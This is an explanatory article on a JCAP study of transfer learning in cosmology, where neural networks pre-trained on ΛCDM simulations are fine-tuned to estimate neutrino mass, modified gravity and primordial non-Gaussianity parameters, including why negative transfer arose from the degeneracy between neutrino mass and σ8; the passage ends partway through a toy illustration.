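# Must AI unlearn standard cosmology to find new physics? The June 2026 JCAP transfer-learning study

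## What is the study about, and what does a reader need to know first?

In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025), Veena Krishnaraj, Adrian Bayer, Christian Kragh Jespersen and Peter Melchior asked whether a neural network can learn to measure new physics from fewer simulated universes if it first trains on ones that follow ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. The new-physics simulations add massive neutrinos, a change to the law of gravity, or an unusual pattern in the early universe. Training on ΛCDM first can cut the number of new-physics simulations needed by up to about a factor of ten. But when simulations with massive neutrinos were scarce, a network trained this way measured neutrino mass worse than one that skipped the ΛCDM training.

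Krishnaraj is an undergraduate at Princeton University, according to ScienceBlog's *To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget the Old* (2026). Bayer is a cosmologist at Princeton and the Flatiron Institute in New York, and Jespersen and Melchior are also at Princeton. The study first came out in October 2025 as a preprint and a short paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics (JCAP) published it in June 2026. The journal version differs somewhat from the preprint, since ScienceBlog describes a check on the neutrino result that the preprint lacks.

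The network in the study is a small program that estimates parameters. Its input is a list of numbers that summarizes how matter clumps in one simulated universe. Its output is a shorter list, with an estimate of each parameter used to create that universe. The network is not a chatbot and cannot propose a theory, though headlines about an AI that must forget old physics can suggest otherwise. The researchers decide beforehand which parameters it will estimate, including the ones for new physics, and train it on simulations whose parameter values they already know.

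### ΛCDM and its five parameters

ΛCDM describes a universe of ordinary matter, cold dark matter and a cosmological constant, with gravity following Einstein's general relativity. Dark matter neither emits nor absorbs noticeable light, and "cold" means it moved slowly compared with light when structure began to form. The cosmological constant, written Λ, represents dark energy in this model and makes the expansion of space speed up. On current estimates, about 68% of the universe's energy is dark energy, about 27% is dark matter, and the rest is ordinary matter.

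The theory does not predict these amounts, so cosmologists have to measure them, along with a few other numbers. Observations now fix many of the key ones to one or two significant figures, according to *Cosmological Parameters* (Cortês, Lahav and Liddle, 2026). The study's network learned five of these numbers. The table gives their values in the reference universe of Quijote, the family of simulations the study draws on. *The Quijote Simulations* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) introduced that family.

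| Parameter | What it measures | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Density of all matter, as a fraction of the density at which space is flat | 0.3175 |
| Ωb | The same fraction for ordinary matter alone | 0.049 |
| h | Today's expansion rate, in units of 100 km per second per megaparsec | 0.6711 |
| ns | How the strength of the early universe's ripples depends on their size | 0.9624 |
| σ8 | How strongly matter clumps on scales of about 8 megaparsecs/h | 0.834 |

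A megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years. Cosmologists often divide distances by h, because many of their distance measurements depend on the expansion rate.

If ns were exactly 1, the early ripples would start out equally strong at every size; a value slightly below 1 makes the larger ones a little stronger. σ8 is the typical amount by which the density inside a randomly placed sphere with a radius of 8 megaparsecs/h (about 39 million light-years) differs from the average, here about 83%. Strictly, it is the difference there would be if the early ripples had simply grown in proportion, without the complications that gravity adds once clumps become dense. Of the five parameters, σ8 matters most for what went wrong with the neutrinos.

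Recent galaxy surveys give cosmologists reasons to look beyond ΛCDM. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year survey do not quite fit the model. Another survey, of millions of galaxies, suggests that the universe's expansion departs from it. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" by that result. These findings do not settle which of the many alternatives is right, and each one that cosmologists want to test needs its own simulations.

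### The three kinds of new physics

Neutrinos are very light particles that hardly interact with anything. The study's ΛCDM simulations treat them as massless, but experiments that measure neutrinos changing from one type into another show that at least two of the three kinds have mass. These experiments also show that the summed mass, Mν, is at least roughly 0.06 electronvolts (eV) if one kind is heavy and two are light, or 0.10 eV if two are heavy. This "new physics" is therefore known to exist, though the exact value of Mν is still unknown.

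Massive neutrinos move too fast to settle into small clumps of matter, so they don't help those clumps grow, and the universe has less small-scale structure. Galaxy surveys can look for this effect, and their upper limits on neutrino mass are now close to the minimum possible mass. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from a project that maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, gives an upper limit of 0.0592 eV if ΛCDM is otherwise correct. Laboratory measurements of radioactive decay give a much looser limit of 1.35 eV, according to the review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026). The preprint gives a range of 0.01 to 1.0 eV for neutrino mass in its modified-gravity simulations, so most of those simulated universes have much heavier neutrinos than ours seems to have. This wide range is a sensible way to teach a network what the effect looks like, but a network could have a low average error over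 the whole range and still be imprecise near 0.06 eV.

The second addition changes gravity. General relativity follows from a formula called the Einstein–Hilbert action, in which the curvature of spacetime appears as a single quantity, R. A family of alternatives replaces R with R + f(R), where f is some function of the curvature, and the study uses the version that Wayne Hu and Ignacy Sawicki proposed in 2007. The extra term acts like an additional attractive force, so matter clumps faster. The force fades in dense places, an effect called screening, which is how such a theory can agree with precise tests in the solar system. One parameter, fR0, sets the strength of the change. In the preprint it ranges from −3 × 10⁻⁴ to 0, and at 0 the theory reduces to general relativity.

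The 2,048 simulations in this set vary both neutrino mass and fR0, so the modified-gravity test covers two additions at once. Heavier neutrinos weaken clumping, while the extra force strengthens it.

The third addition concerns the ripples from which all structure grew. In ΛCDM they are very nearly Gaussian, which means that their heights follow a bell curve and that ripples of different sizes are independent of one another. Primordial non-Gaussianity is a departure from this pattern, and a parameter called fNL sets its size. In the "local" type, the gravitational potential Φ at each point is a Gaussian potential φ plus a small amount of its own square:

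Φ = φ + fNL (φ² − ⟨φ²⟩)

The angle brackets stand for an average over space. The squared term links small ripples to large ones, so small-scale clumping becomes stronger in some broad regions than in others. The "equilateral" type links ripples of similar size instead. Both types change how many of the rarest and densest peaks form and how matter clumps later.

Each type has 1,000 simulations, but the two sets vary different parameters, which affects how to read the results. The equilateral set varies fNL and four of the five ΛCDM parameters, fixing only Ωb. The local set fixes all five, so the network only has to infer fNL.

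### Why learn from simulated universes?

Researchers usually measure a parameter by writing down a formula for what the data should look like at each possible value and finding the value that fits best. This works well for the universe on its largest scales, because ripples in the density of matter are still small there and grow in a simple way. On smaller scales, gravity has pulled matter into clumps and filaments, leaving nearly empty voids, and nobody has a formula for the probability of a given arrangement.

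A computer can still produce such arrangements. In simulation-based inference, researchers pick many sets of parameter values, simulate a universe for each, and train a neural network to infer the parameters from the simulated universe. Training requires many simulations, and *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* says that accurate ones can be "prohibitively expensive" to produce in the numbers needed.

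Each simulation in the study follows 512³ dark matter particles, about 134 million, inside a cube 1,000 megaparsecs/h on a side. Each particle represents an enormous amount of matter. The simulation begins roughly 12 million years after the Big Bang, with the particles almost evenly spread, and the code then repeatedly calculates how gravity moves them. Simulations with massive neutrinos need another 512³ particles to represent the neutrinos. The first 44,100 Quijote simulations took more than 35 million hours of processor time, and Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues built them partly to provide enough training data for machine learning. In *AI Learned How the Universe Works* (2026), Bayer told Gizmodo that the aim was to find methods that work "without requiring huge new simulation suites for every scenario."

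The preprint scores a network by its mean squared error, or MSE. It rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that errors in different parameters are comparable, then squares the difference between the network's estimate and the true value and averages the squares over many test universes. For example, if σ8 runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and the network is off by 0.04, the error is a tenth of the range and the squared error is 0.01.

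The estimate with the lowest possible mean squared error is the average of the true values across all universes in the training range that would produce the same data. That average is close to the truth when the data determine the value precisely, but if universes with quite different neutrino masses produce nearly the same data, even a perfect network can only give an intermediate value. A poor score may therefore come from bad training or from data that do not contain the answer, and comparing the network with one trained differently helps to tell which.

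The study uses only simulated data. Researchers usually go on to turn simulations into mock images and catalogs and compare them with telescope maps, as Bayer describes in the Simons Foundation's *Unveiling the Universe's Origins and Current State by Modeling Its Many Faces* (2026). The study's simulations contain no galaxies, gas or telescope noise, but Bayer told Gizmodo that the group plans to add such complications next.

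### What the network receives: two kinds of power spectrum

The network receives a summary of the 134 million particle positions, and the choice of summary matters a great deal.

The power spectrum, P(k), measures how much matter clumps at each length scale. To compute it, cosmologists first express the density at every point as a fractional departure from the average, δ = ρ/ρ̄ − 1, where ρ is the local density and ρ̄ is the mean. They then split this map into waves of different lengths, as a sound can be split into pitches, and average the squared amplitudes of waves of similar length. The result is one number for each band of the wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, so a higher k means a smaller scale.

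The power spectrum contains all the statistical information in a Gaussian map, but the present-day universe is not Gaussian on small scales, so some information is lost there. The power spectrum records the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up, which is what produces filaments and voids. It is also strongly influenced by the densest objects. This is a drawback for studying neutrinos, which spread almost evenly through space and so make up a tiny share of the matter in a galaxy cluster and a much larger share in a void.

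The marked power spectrum is a way around this. Before computing the spectrum, one multiplies each location by a weight, the "mark", that depends on the density around it. Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Marked Power Spectrum to Detect the Signature of Neutrinos*, used this one:

m = [(1 + δs) / (1 + δs + δR)]^p

Here δR is the departure from average density within a distance R of the point, and δs and p are settings. The authors tried 125 combinations and got the best results for neutrinos with R = 10 megaparsecs/h, p = 2 and δs = 0.25. With those settings, a place of average density has a weight of 1, a void with 80% less matter than average has a weight of about 7.7, and a region with five times the average density has a weight of about 0.06.

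Massara and colleagues calculated the smallest error on neutrino mass that each summary could allow, for a volume the size of one simulation. For a map of all matter, including neutrinos, the error fell from 0.83 eV with the ordinary power spectrum to 0.017 eV with the marked one. When they left the neutrinos out of the map, it fell only from 1.4 to 0.50 eV. Telescopes see galaxies, which trace matter without neutrinos better than they trace all matter, and the marked spectrum's advantage is smaller still for galaxies. *Cosmological Information in the Marked Power Spectrum of the Galaxy Field* (Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2022) used mock galaxies and found that a single marked spectrum tightened the measurement of neutrino mass by 15 to 25%.

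Krishnaraj and colleagues ran their neutrino test with both summaries to see how transfer learning depends on the amount of information in the data. Transfer learning did harm only with the marked power spectrum, which carries more information about neutrinos.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's estimates move closer to the known answers. The simplest approach is training from scratch, in which the weights start at random values and the network trains only on simulations of the physics in question. For example, one could train a new network on only 50 simulations with massive neutrinos. Training from scratch is the baseline for comparison with the other approaches in the study.

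The alternative trains the network in two stages. Pre-training uses only ΛCDM simulations; one network in the preprint had 22,000 of them. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and uses simulations that go beyond ΛCDM, such as the same 50 with massive neutrinos. ΛCDM has five parameters and the models beyond it have six or seven, so the network needs extra outputs for fine-tuning. The study's main design includes them from the start as dummy nodes, which training ignores in the first stage and assigns to the new parameters in the second.

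Transfer learning means reusing what a network learned on one task so that it needs less data for another. Companies build chatbots this way, first training them on a huge body of text and then adapting them to particular jobs. ScienceBlog reports that Bayer compared the method to reading a basic book on a subject before the complicated one. Cosmologists had already used it to move from coarse simulations to detailed ones that take more computing. In that case the better simulations refine what the network has learned. Krishnaraj and colleagues changed the physics between the two stages of training, so something the network learned in the first could be wrong in the second.

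Negative transfer occurs when a head start from earlier training makes the result worse than training from scratch. Someone who has typed for years on an English keyboard will keep hitting the wrong key on a German one, where Y and Z are swapped, while a complete beginner has no such habit to overcome. With enough practice, the experienced typist recovers and is faster overall. Whether the old skill helps or hurts can therefore depend on how much the typist has practiced on the new keyboard and which letters the text uses.

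The last term is degeneracy. Two parameters are degenerate when changing one has nearly the same effect on the data as changing the other. Similarly, if you know only that a rectangle's area is 12, you cannot tell whether it measures 3 by 4 or 2 by 6. Neutrino mass and σ8 are degenerate in the ordinary power spectrum because heavier neutrinos and a lower σ8 both reduce clumping on small scales. *The imprints of massive neutrinos on the three-point correlation function* (2025) notes that the two effects can differ by less than 1%. More data of the same kind would help only slowly. A different measurement can help much more, just as knowing the rectangle's perimeter would determine its sides. The 2025 paper compares the density at three points at a time instead of two, which captures the shapes of structures as well as their sizes.

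Krishnaraj and colleagues attribute the negative transfer to degeneracy, meaning that neutrinos' effects on the data closely resemble something the network had already learned to interpret as σ8. Other accounts of negative transfer often blame a large mismatch between the old data and the new. *Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* (2026) starts from that description.

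## How many simulations did pre-training save, and on which parameters?

In the test with massive neutrinos and the ordinary power spectrum, a network pre-trained on ΛCDM needed almost ten times fewer neutrino simulations than one trained from scratch. This saving is measured using the sum of the errors on all six parameters. The improvement came from ΛCDM parameters, and the estimate of neutrino mass hardly changed.

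### The simulations

For pre-training, Krishnaraj and colleagues used Quijote's Big Sobol Sequence, a set of 32,768 ΛCDM simulations. A Sobol sequence is a way of choosing points that cover a space evenly, and here the space has five dimensions, one for each ΛCDM parameter. The ranges are wide, for example 0.1 to 0.5 for Ωm and 0.5 to 0.9 for h.

The sets with new physics are much smaller. Their parameter values come from a Latin hypercube, another way of covering the space evenly, which cuts each parameter's range into as many steps as there are simulations and uses every step once. The researchers split each set the same way, with 70% of the simulations for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They used the training simulations to adjust the weights, the validation simulations to tell when further training had stopped helping, and the test simulations to calculate the final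 score.

| Set | Simulations | Available for training | New parameters to infer | ΛCDM parameters that vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | 32,768 | about 22,900 | none | all five |
| Massive neutrinos | 2,000 | 1,400 | Mν | all five |
| Modified gravity | 2,048 | about 1,430 | Mν and fR0 | all five |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | 700 | fNL | all but Ωb |
| Local non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | 700 | fNL | none |

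The researchers pre-trained networks on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 22,000 simulations. The largest set included nearly all of the ΛCDM simulations set aside for training. They then fine-tuned each network on subsets ranging from a few dozen simulations upward and measured the error at each size. The baseline was the error of a network trained from scratch on the same subset.

The neutrino simulations also vary w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant and here ranges from −1.3 to −0.7. The network sees a snapshot of the matter at a single moment, and w has almost no effect on that snapshot because it mainly affects how space expanded over time. In early trials, the network learned nothing useful about w, and including it in the outputs seemed to make the other estimates worse, so the researchers left it out.

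The extra force in modified gravity makes matter clump more, so σ8 could mean either the clumping in the modified universe or the clumping that the same universe would have under general relativity. Krishnaraj and colleagues chose the second meaning, which the network learns in pre-training.

### The network and its dummy nodes

The network's input is a list of 79 numbers, each giving the strength of clumping in one narrow band of k. The bands have equal widths and run from 0.0089 to 0.5 h per megaparsec, or wavelengths from about 700 down to 13 megaparsecs/h. The numbers pass through up to three hidden layers of 4 to 500 units each, and every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. The last step squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1 to match the rescaled parameters.

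An automatic search tried 100 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and their width. Each published score is the median of the ten best networks, so one lucky run does not determine the result.

A network that will later estimate neutrino mass (Mν) has six outputs from the beginning. During pre-training, the sixth is a dummy node. It produces a number for every simulated universe, but the error calculation counts only the five ΛCDM parameters. Training adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error, so the dummy node's output causes no adjustments. At the start of fine-tuning, the researchers assign this output to neutrino mass and include its errors in the calculation. All the weights can now change, including those in the hidden layers. The modified-gravity network has two dummy nodes because it must add both Mν and fR0.

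The preprint describes the dummy nodes as extra capacity that makes the network easier to adapt, and this design did better than the two alternatives the researchers tried. It is not obvious why, because an output whose error never counts cannot affect what the hidden layers learn, so pre-training should leave those layers much the same with or without it. One possible benefit is a better starting point. Weight decay during training keeps shrinking all weights slightly, and a dummy node has no error signal to push its weights back up. If they shrink close to zero, the node's output settles near 0.5, the middle of the range, which is a reasonable first guess for a parameter the network has not yet learned.

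The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The search covered rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ in pre-training and from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ in fine-tuning, so the upper limit fell by a factor of 100. Large steps are riskier in fine-tuning because a few of them, based on 50 simulations, could erase what the network learned from 22,000 in pre-training.

A low learning rate can also make the results worse. *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* describes a network trained first on simulations that took little compute, then on accurate ones at a learning rate 20 times lower. With the full set of accurate simulations, it performed slightly worse than a network trained on them from scratch. Raising the learning rate removed the gap. The low rate had apparently kept the weights near a solution that suited the first set of simulations slightly better than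 the accurate ones.

### What counts as a good score?

The square root of an MSE gives the typical error as a fraction of the parameter's range. The range for neutrino mass is 0.01 to 1.0 eV, so an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of about 0.1 eV.

It helps to know what a network would score if it had learned nothing. Suppose it ignored the data and always answered with the middle of the range. For true values x spread evenly between 0 and 1, its MSE would be

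∫₀¹ (x − ½)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

This is a typical error of 29% of the range, or 0.29 eV for neutrino mass. A network that scores near 0.083 on a parameter has therefore learned almost nothing about it, even though the score may look good because it is small.

The total MSE adds up the MSEs of all the parameters with equal weight. For the six parameters in the neutrino test, always guessing the middle of each parameter's range would give a total a little under 0.5. The totals in the preprint fall from about 0.26 with few simulations to about 0.14 with many.

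### The savings in total error

Of the savings Krishnaraj and colleagues single out, the largest was for neutrinos with the ordinary power spectrum. There, the pre-trained network had a lower total error than one without pre-training at every number of fine-tuning simulations, and it needed almost an order of magnitude fewer simulations to reach a given total error. With the marked power spectrum, its total error was also lower, but it did worse on neutrino mass and σ8 when simulations were scarce.

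Modified gravity gave similar savings in total error. Pre-training also helped with equilateral non-Gaussianity, but it made no difference with local non-Gaussianity because the five ΛCDM parameters are fixed in those simulations. Pre-training teaches a network to tell the effects of these parameters apart, but here any difference in the power spectrum comes from fNL, apart from random variation between simulations. A network can learn that from scratch. The result therefore has little to do with how hard it is to transfer to local non-Gaussianity. The researchers included this test to show what happens when the two training stages cover different ranges of ΛCDM parameters.

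In the cases that benefited, 2,000 pre-training simulations were enough to see an improvement, and 22,000 gave a larger one. This matters for anyone without access to a set as large as the Big Sobol Sequence. Quijote also has a separate set of 2,000 ΛCDM simulations arranged for machine learning, according to *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?* (2025).

The preprint reports that pre-training cut the number of simulations needed by "up to an order of magnitude", and its most specific figure, for neutrinos, is a factor of "almost" ten. The press release for the journal article instead gives the reduction as more than a factor of ten.

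Pre-training can reduce the number of simulations needed tenfold while improving accuracy only slightly, because the error falls slowly as simulations are added. The preprint's appendix, which gives the error for each parameter separately, describes the improvements in the neutrino test as modest and limited to some ΛCDM parameters when training data are very scarce. Suppose a network trained from scratch has a total error of 0.20 with 100 simulations and 0.18 with 1,000. If pre-training lowers the error to 0.18 with 100, it saves 900 simulations but reduces the error by only a tenth. That is a large saving for an analysis that needs an error of 0.18, but an analysis limited to 100 simulations in any case gets only slightly better estimates.

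### Did the new parameters benefit?

When the network used the ordinary power spectrum, pre-training improved the estimates of neutrino mass and σ8 little or not at all. In the modified-gravity test, the errors on fR0, neutrino mass and σ8 were nearly identical with and without pre-training. So the lower totals in these two tests must come from the remaining ΛCDM parameters: Ωm, Ωb, h and ns.

The exception is equilateral fNL, where pre-training improved the estimates of fNL itself, Ωm, h and ns, and left only those of σ8 and the constant Ωb about the same. Krishnaraj and colleagues attribute this to weak degeneracy. They say equilateral non-Gaussianity barely affects the estimates of most ΛCDM parameters, so what the network learned about them in pre-training remains valid.

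The next table compares the networks' errors on the new parameters with the error from always guessing the middle of the range. All these tests used the ordinary power spectrum. The networks' figures are approximate because they come from the scales of the preprint's plots. They cover both kinds of network and all sizes of training set, so the lower number is roughly the best result any network achieved.

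| Test | Parameter | Typical error from guessing | Typical error of the networks | Did pre-training help with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive neutrinos | Mν | 0.29 eV | 0.25 to 0.29 eV | Little or not at all |
| Modified gravity | Mν | 0.29 eV | 0.26 to 0.30 eV | Little or not at all |
| Modified gravity | fR0 | 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.81 to 0.92 × 10⁻⁴ | Little or not at all |
| Equilateral | fNL | 346 | 300 to 360 | Yes |
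| Local | fNL | 173 | 39 to 67 | No |

Even the best networks were barely better than guessing at neutrino mass, probably mostly because the data contained so little information about it. Massara and colleagues had calculated that the ordinary power spectrum of one such volume cannot constrain neutrino mass to better than 0.83 eV, which is almost as wide as the entire range in the simulations. No training method could have made much difference, so the ordinary power spectrum is a poor test of whether pre-training helps or hinders a search for neutrino mass, and the marked power spectrum is a better one.

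The result for fR0 looks much the same, with errors close to those of guessing. The preprint attributes this to degeneracy between fR0, neutrino mass and σ8.

Pre-training helps with equilateral fNL, but the best typical error is still about 300, in a range that runs from −600 to 600. The networks measured local fNL far more precisely, because nothing else varied in those simulations, but pre-training didn't help there. So in the tests with the ordinary power spectrum, the network never both measured a new parameter well and needed fewer simulations to do it. The tests do show that with pre-training, it takes fewer simulations to measure *ordinary* parameters in a universe with new physics.

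That is still useful, because measuring neutrino mass requires estimating the ΛCDM parameters at the same time, and an error in one can easily cause an error in the other. These parameters probably benefit because fifty simulations are very few points in a six-dimensional space, with hardly any combinations of, say, a high ns and a low h. The pre-training simulations include thousands, and adding neutrinos changes the effects of ns and h only slightly.

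More neutrino simulations might have improved the scores further, with or without pre-training. *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference* (Saoulis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study of Quijote power spectra as finding that a network's gains begin to level off only near 4,000 simulations, and the neutrino set has 1,400 for training. Krishnaraj and colleagues report that the two kinds of network perform alike at the larger training-set sizes, but those are around a thousand simulations, so both may still improve with more.

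### How many simulations did each network really use?

The preprint's simulation counts exclude the validation set. The researchers kept the validation and test sets at full size when they reduced the training set, so a network fine-tuned on 50 neutrino simulations still relied on another 300 to determine when to stop training.

Both kinds of network used the same 300 validation simulations, so the comparison between them is fair, but the practical saving is smaller than the ratio of training-set sizes. If training from scratch takes 1,000 simulations and fine-tuning takes 100, adding the validation simulations brings the totals to 1,300 and 400, and the saving falls from a factor of ten to just over three. A research group that can run only a few simulations could use a smaller validation set, but it would then be less able to judge when to stop training, and the preprint does not test how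 much accuracy would be lost.

### Why is it easier to move from cheap simulations to accurate ones?

Other cosmologists have reported similar or somewhat larger savings from transferring a network from simulations that take little compute to more accurate ones, with the network estimating the same parameters in both stages.

In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, the simulations that take less computing power include only gravity. The more accurate ones, from the CAMELS project, also follow gas, stars and the energy that black holes and exploding stars release. The network takes maps of dark matter and gives a probability for each possible value of the parameters, rather than a single best value. Pre-training reduced the number of accurate simulations needed by a factor of 8 when the network estimated only Ωm and σ8. The factor was 10 to 15 when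 it estimated five ΛCDM parameters, although even the best networks extracted almost no information about Ωb and h.

The size of the saving depends on the standard used. In the two-parameter test, a pre-trained network with 200 accurate maps gave the true values a higher probability than a network trained from scratch on 6,400, which would be a factor of 32. But the pre-trained network was overconfident, meaning the true values fell outside its stated margins of error too often. It needed 800 maps before its margins were about as reliable as those of the other network at 6,400, which gives the factor of 8. The factor of ten from Krishnaraj and colleagues rests on a looser standard, because their networks give one number per parameter and no margin of error, so nobody can check them for overconfidence.

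The 2026 paper by Saoulis and colleagues comes closer to a real survey. It studies weak lensing, in which the gravity of matter along the line of sight slightly distorts the shapes of distant galaxies, using mock maps that imitate those of the Kilo-Degree Survey, including their noise. The researchers pre-trained on about 100,000 mock observations made from random maps with roughly the right statistics, which take less computation because they don't simulate how gravity moves matter. They then fine-tuned on full gravity simulations. Sixty of these, about a tenth of what training from scratch required, were enough to give informative estimates with reliable margins of error.

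Those 60 simulations provide more data than 60 of Quijote's would. Each covers the whole sky, and the researchers cut 20 survey-sized pieces out of it and gave each piece four versions of the noise, producing 4,800 mock observations in total. The count of 60 also depends on averaging nine fine-tuned networks, since a single network needed about 120 simulations. However, the 60 include the simulations used for validation, while the preprint's counts exclude them.

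Yamamoto and Bayer (2026), in *FastPM*, offer the closest comparison, because their network also works from the power spectrum of matter and Bayer took part in both projects. They pre-trained on quick, approximate gravity simulations and fine-tuned on CAMELS, again to estimate Ωm and σ8. With the larger pre-training sets, the network reached a fixed level of accuracy with as little as 5% of the accurate simulations it would otherwise need, when those also contained only gravity. The figure was 7% for dark matter in simulations with gas and stars, and 15% for all matter in those simulations. The saving therefore shrank from a factor of about 20 to about 7 as the accurate simulations included more physics that the approximate ones lacked.

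In all these studies, the pre-training simulations, which take less compute, already vary the parameters that the network must estimate after fine-tuning. A higher σ8 means more clumping in both the pre-training and fine-tuning simulations. The pre-training simulations may get the amount slightly wrong, especially on small scales, and fine-tuning corrects it. Gas and stars introduce new parameters, but the network doesn't have to estimate them. It only has to learn that they add uncertainty to the data.

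Pre-training on ΛCDM gives the network no such preview. Neutrino mass, fR0 and fNL are zero in all 32,768 simulations, so the network cannot learn their effects. It can benefit only indirectly, by getting better at recognizing the effects of everything else. Saoulis and colleagues say that adding new parameters between the two stages is a practical problem they did not address, and they mention dummy outputs as a simple approach from earlier work.

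Even in the easier kind of transfer, the weak-lensing networks became overconfident after pre-training on the random maps, and Saoulis and colleagues write that it took around 100 accurate simulations to "unlearn" this. They also saw a possible case of negative transfer, in which pre-training makes a result worse. One of their parameters describes how the alignment of neighboring galaxies depends on the mass of the dark matter clumps around them. The pre-trained network measured it very slightly less precisely than a network trained from scratch on the full set of simulations. The random maps contain no realistic clumps, so pre-training may have taught the network to ignore a signal that appears only in the accurate simulations, though the researchers call this explanation speculation.

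Yamamoto and Bayer checked for a similar problem and found no sign of harm. Gas and stars change clumping in a way that resembles a change in σ8, so a network pre-trained without them could have failed to distinguish the two. Their network, however, did not have to estimate how strong the effect of gas and stars is. With neutrinos, the network has to divide the same change in clumping between σ8 and a second parameter that was always zero during pre-training.

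## Why did the network do worse on neutrino mass, and what did it have to unlearn?

The pre-trained network estimated σ8 and neutrino mass worse than one trained from scratch when it used the marked power spectrum and had only a few neutrino simulations for fine-tuning. Its total error over all six parameters was no higher, so the problem would not have been visible from the total alone.

The errors in this total differ greatly in size. Judging by the scales of Krishnaraj and colleagues' plots, the rescaled squared error on σ8 stayed below about 0.015, while the totals ran from about 0.10 to 0.20. The estimate of σ8 could therefore get much worse and barely change the total. The error on neutrino mass contributes more, between about 0.03 and 0.08, so gains on other parameters must have made up for the losses there.

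Those errors on neutrino mass correspond to about 0.17 to 0.28 eV, while always guessing the middle of the range gives an error of 0.29 eV. Even the best networks' error was about ten times the minimum of 0.017 eV that Massara and colleagues calculated for the marked spectrum. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the minimum applies near one reference universe and the networks had to work across a wide range of universes. Still, a gap that large suggests the networks had learned to use only part of the information, even with more than a thousand simulations.

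The preprint is inconsistent about when pre-training did harm. The main text says that it worsened the estimates of σ8 and neutrino mass with the marked spectrum, and sets no limit on the number of simulations. The appendix reports the harm only when neutrino simulations are scarce. The main text also says that pre-training always lowered the total error, while the appendix finds no significant advantage at any number of simulations. Both can be true if the total fell only slightly. The appendix is the safer guide to the harm because it is based on separate results for each parameter. It also adds Ωm to the parameters that the network may have confused with neutrino mass.

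### Why heavier neutrinos resemble a lower σ8

The weakening of clumps by neutrinos sets in below a characteristic scale, as Rossi, Yu and Michaux (2026), in *The Cosmic Web and Its Filaments*, explain. On larger scales neutrinos cluster much as cold dark matter does. Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak (2021), in *Beware of Fake νs*, express this with a weighted average:

δm = (1 − fν) δcb + fν δν

Here δm is the fractional departure from average density for all matter, δcb is the same for cold dark matter and ordinary matter combined, δν is the same for neutrinos, and fν is the neutrinos' share of all matter. On large scales δν ≈ δcb, so δm ≈ δcb too. On small scales δν is close to zero, so δm ≈ (1 − fν) δcb.

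In Quijote's reference universe, neutrinos with a summed mass of 0.4 eV would make up about 3% of all matter. Small-scale density variations would then be 3% weaker. The power spectrum depends on the square of these variations, so it would be about 6% lower, and in practice even lower because neutrinos also slow the clumping of other matter. Reducing σ8 by 3% also lowers the power by about 6%, but on both large and small scales. Telling the two changes apart therefore requires comparing small scales with large ones.

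This comparison is difficult in a single simulated cube because only a few of the longest waves fit inside. By the formula Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak use, a band near k = 0.01 h per megaparsec contains about 30 waves, and its measured power varies by about 25% from one universe to the next by chance. A band near k = 0.5 contains about 80,000 waves, and its power would vary by only 0.5% if the waves were independent.

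*Detecting Neutrino Mass by Combining Matter Clustering, Halos, and Voids* (Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2021) combined the ordinary power spectrum with the number of dark matter halos (dense clumps held together by gravity) of each mass and the number of voids of each size, to separate neutrino mass from σ8 more easily. It calculated the smallest errors possible with one Quijote volume.

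| Measurement | Error on σ8 | Error on Mν |
|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum alone | 0.014 | 0.77 eV |
| Halo counts alone | 0.082 | 1.6 eV |
| Void counts alone | 0.083 | 1.1 eV |
| Power spectrum and halo counts | 0.0016 | 0.061 eV |
| Power spectrum and void counts | 0.0018 | 0.025 eV |
| All three | 0.0015 | 0.018 eV |

Halo counts and void counts each measure neutrino mass less precisely than the power spectrum does. Combining all three is 43 times as precise as using the power spectrum alone, because the effects of neutrino mass and σ8 trade off differently in each. A wrong pair of values for the two can fit the power spectrum as well as the true pair, but it will usually predict the wrong number of halos or voids. The marked spectrum has a similar advantage because it combines information about clumping and voids, but the network has to learn how to use it to separate neutrino mass from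 σ8.

### The old rule and the new one: an illustration

A toy example with two numbers shows how pre-training can get in the way. It is only an illustration, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, and it exaggerates the effect of neutrinos. Let σ stand for σ8 and m for neutrino mass in eV, and suppose that the data consist of the small-scale power s and the large-scale power l:

s = σ − 0.5m

l = σ − 0.1m

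In pre-training, m is always 0, so s and l both equal σ, and the network could estimate σ from either number. If small scales are less noisy, as in the simulations, it will rely mainly on s and learn the rule σ = s.

Now take a universe with σ = 0.8 and m = 0.4. The data are s = 0.6 and l = 0.76, and the old rule gives σ = 0.6, because it attributes all the missing small-scale power to a low σ. To find rules that work, subtract the first equation from the second, which gives l − s = 0.4m. It follows that:

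m = 2.5(l − s)

σ = l + 0.1m = 1.25l − 0.25s

These return the true values, 0.4 and 0.8. The next table compares the weights in the old and new rules.

| Rule | Weight on s | Weight on l |
|---|---|---|
| σ, as learned in pre-training | +1 | 0 |
| σ, once neutrinos have mass | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| m | −2.5 | +2.5 |

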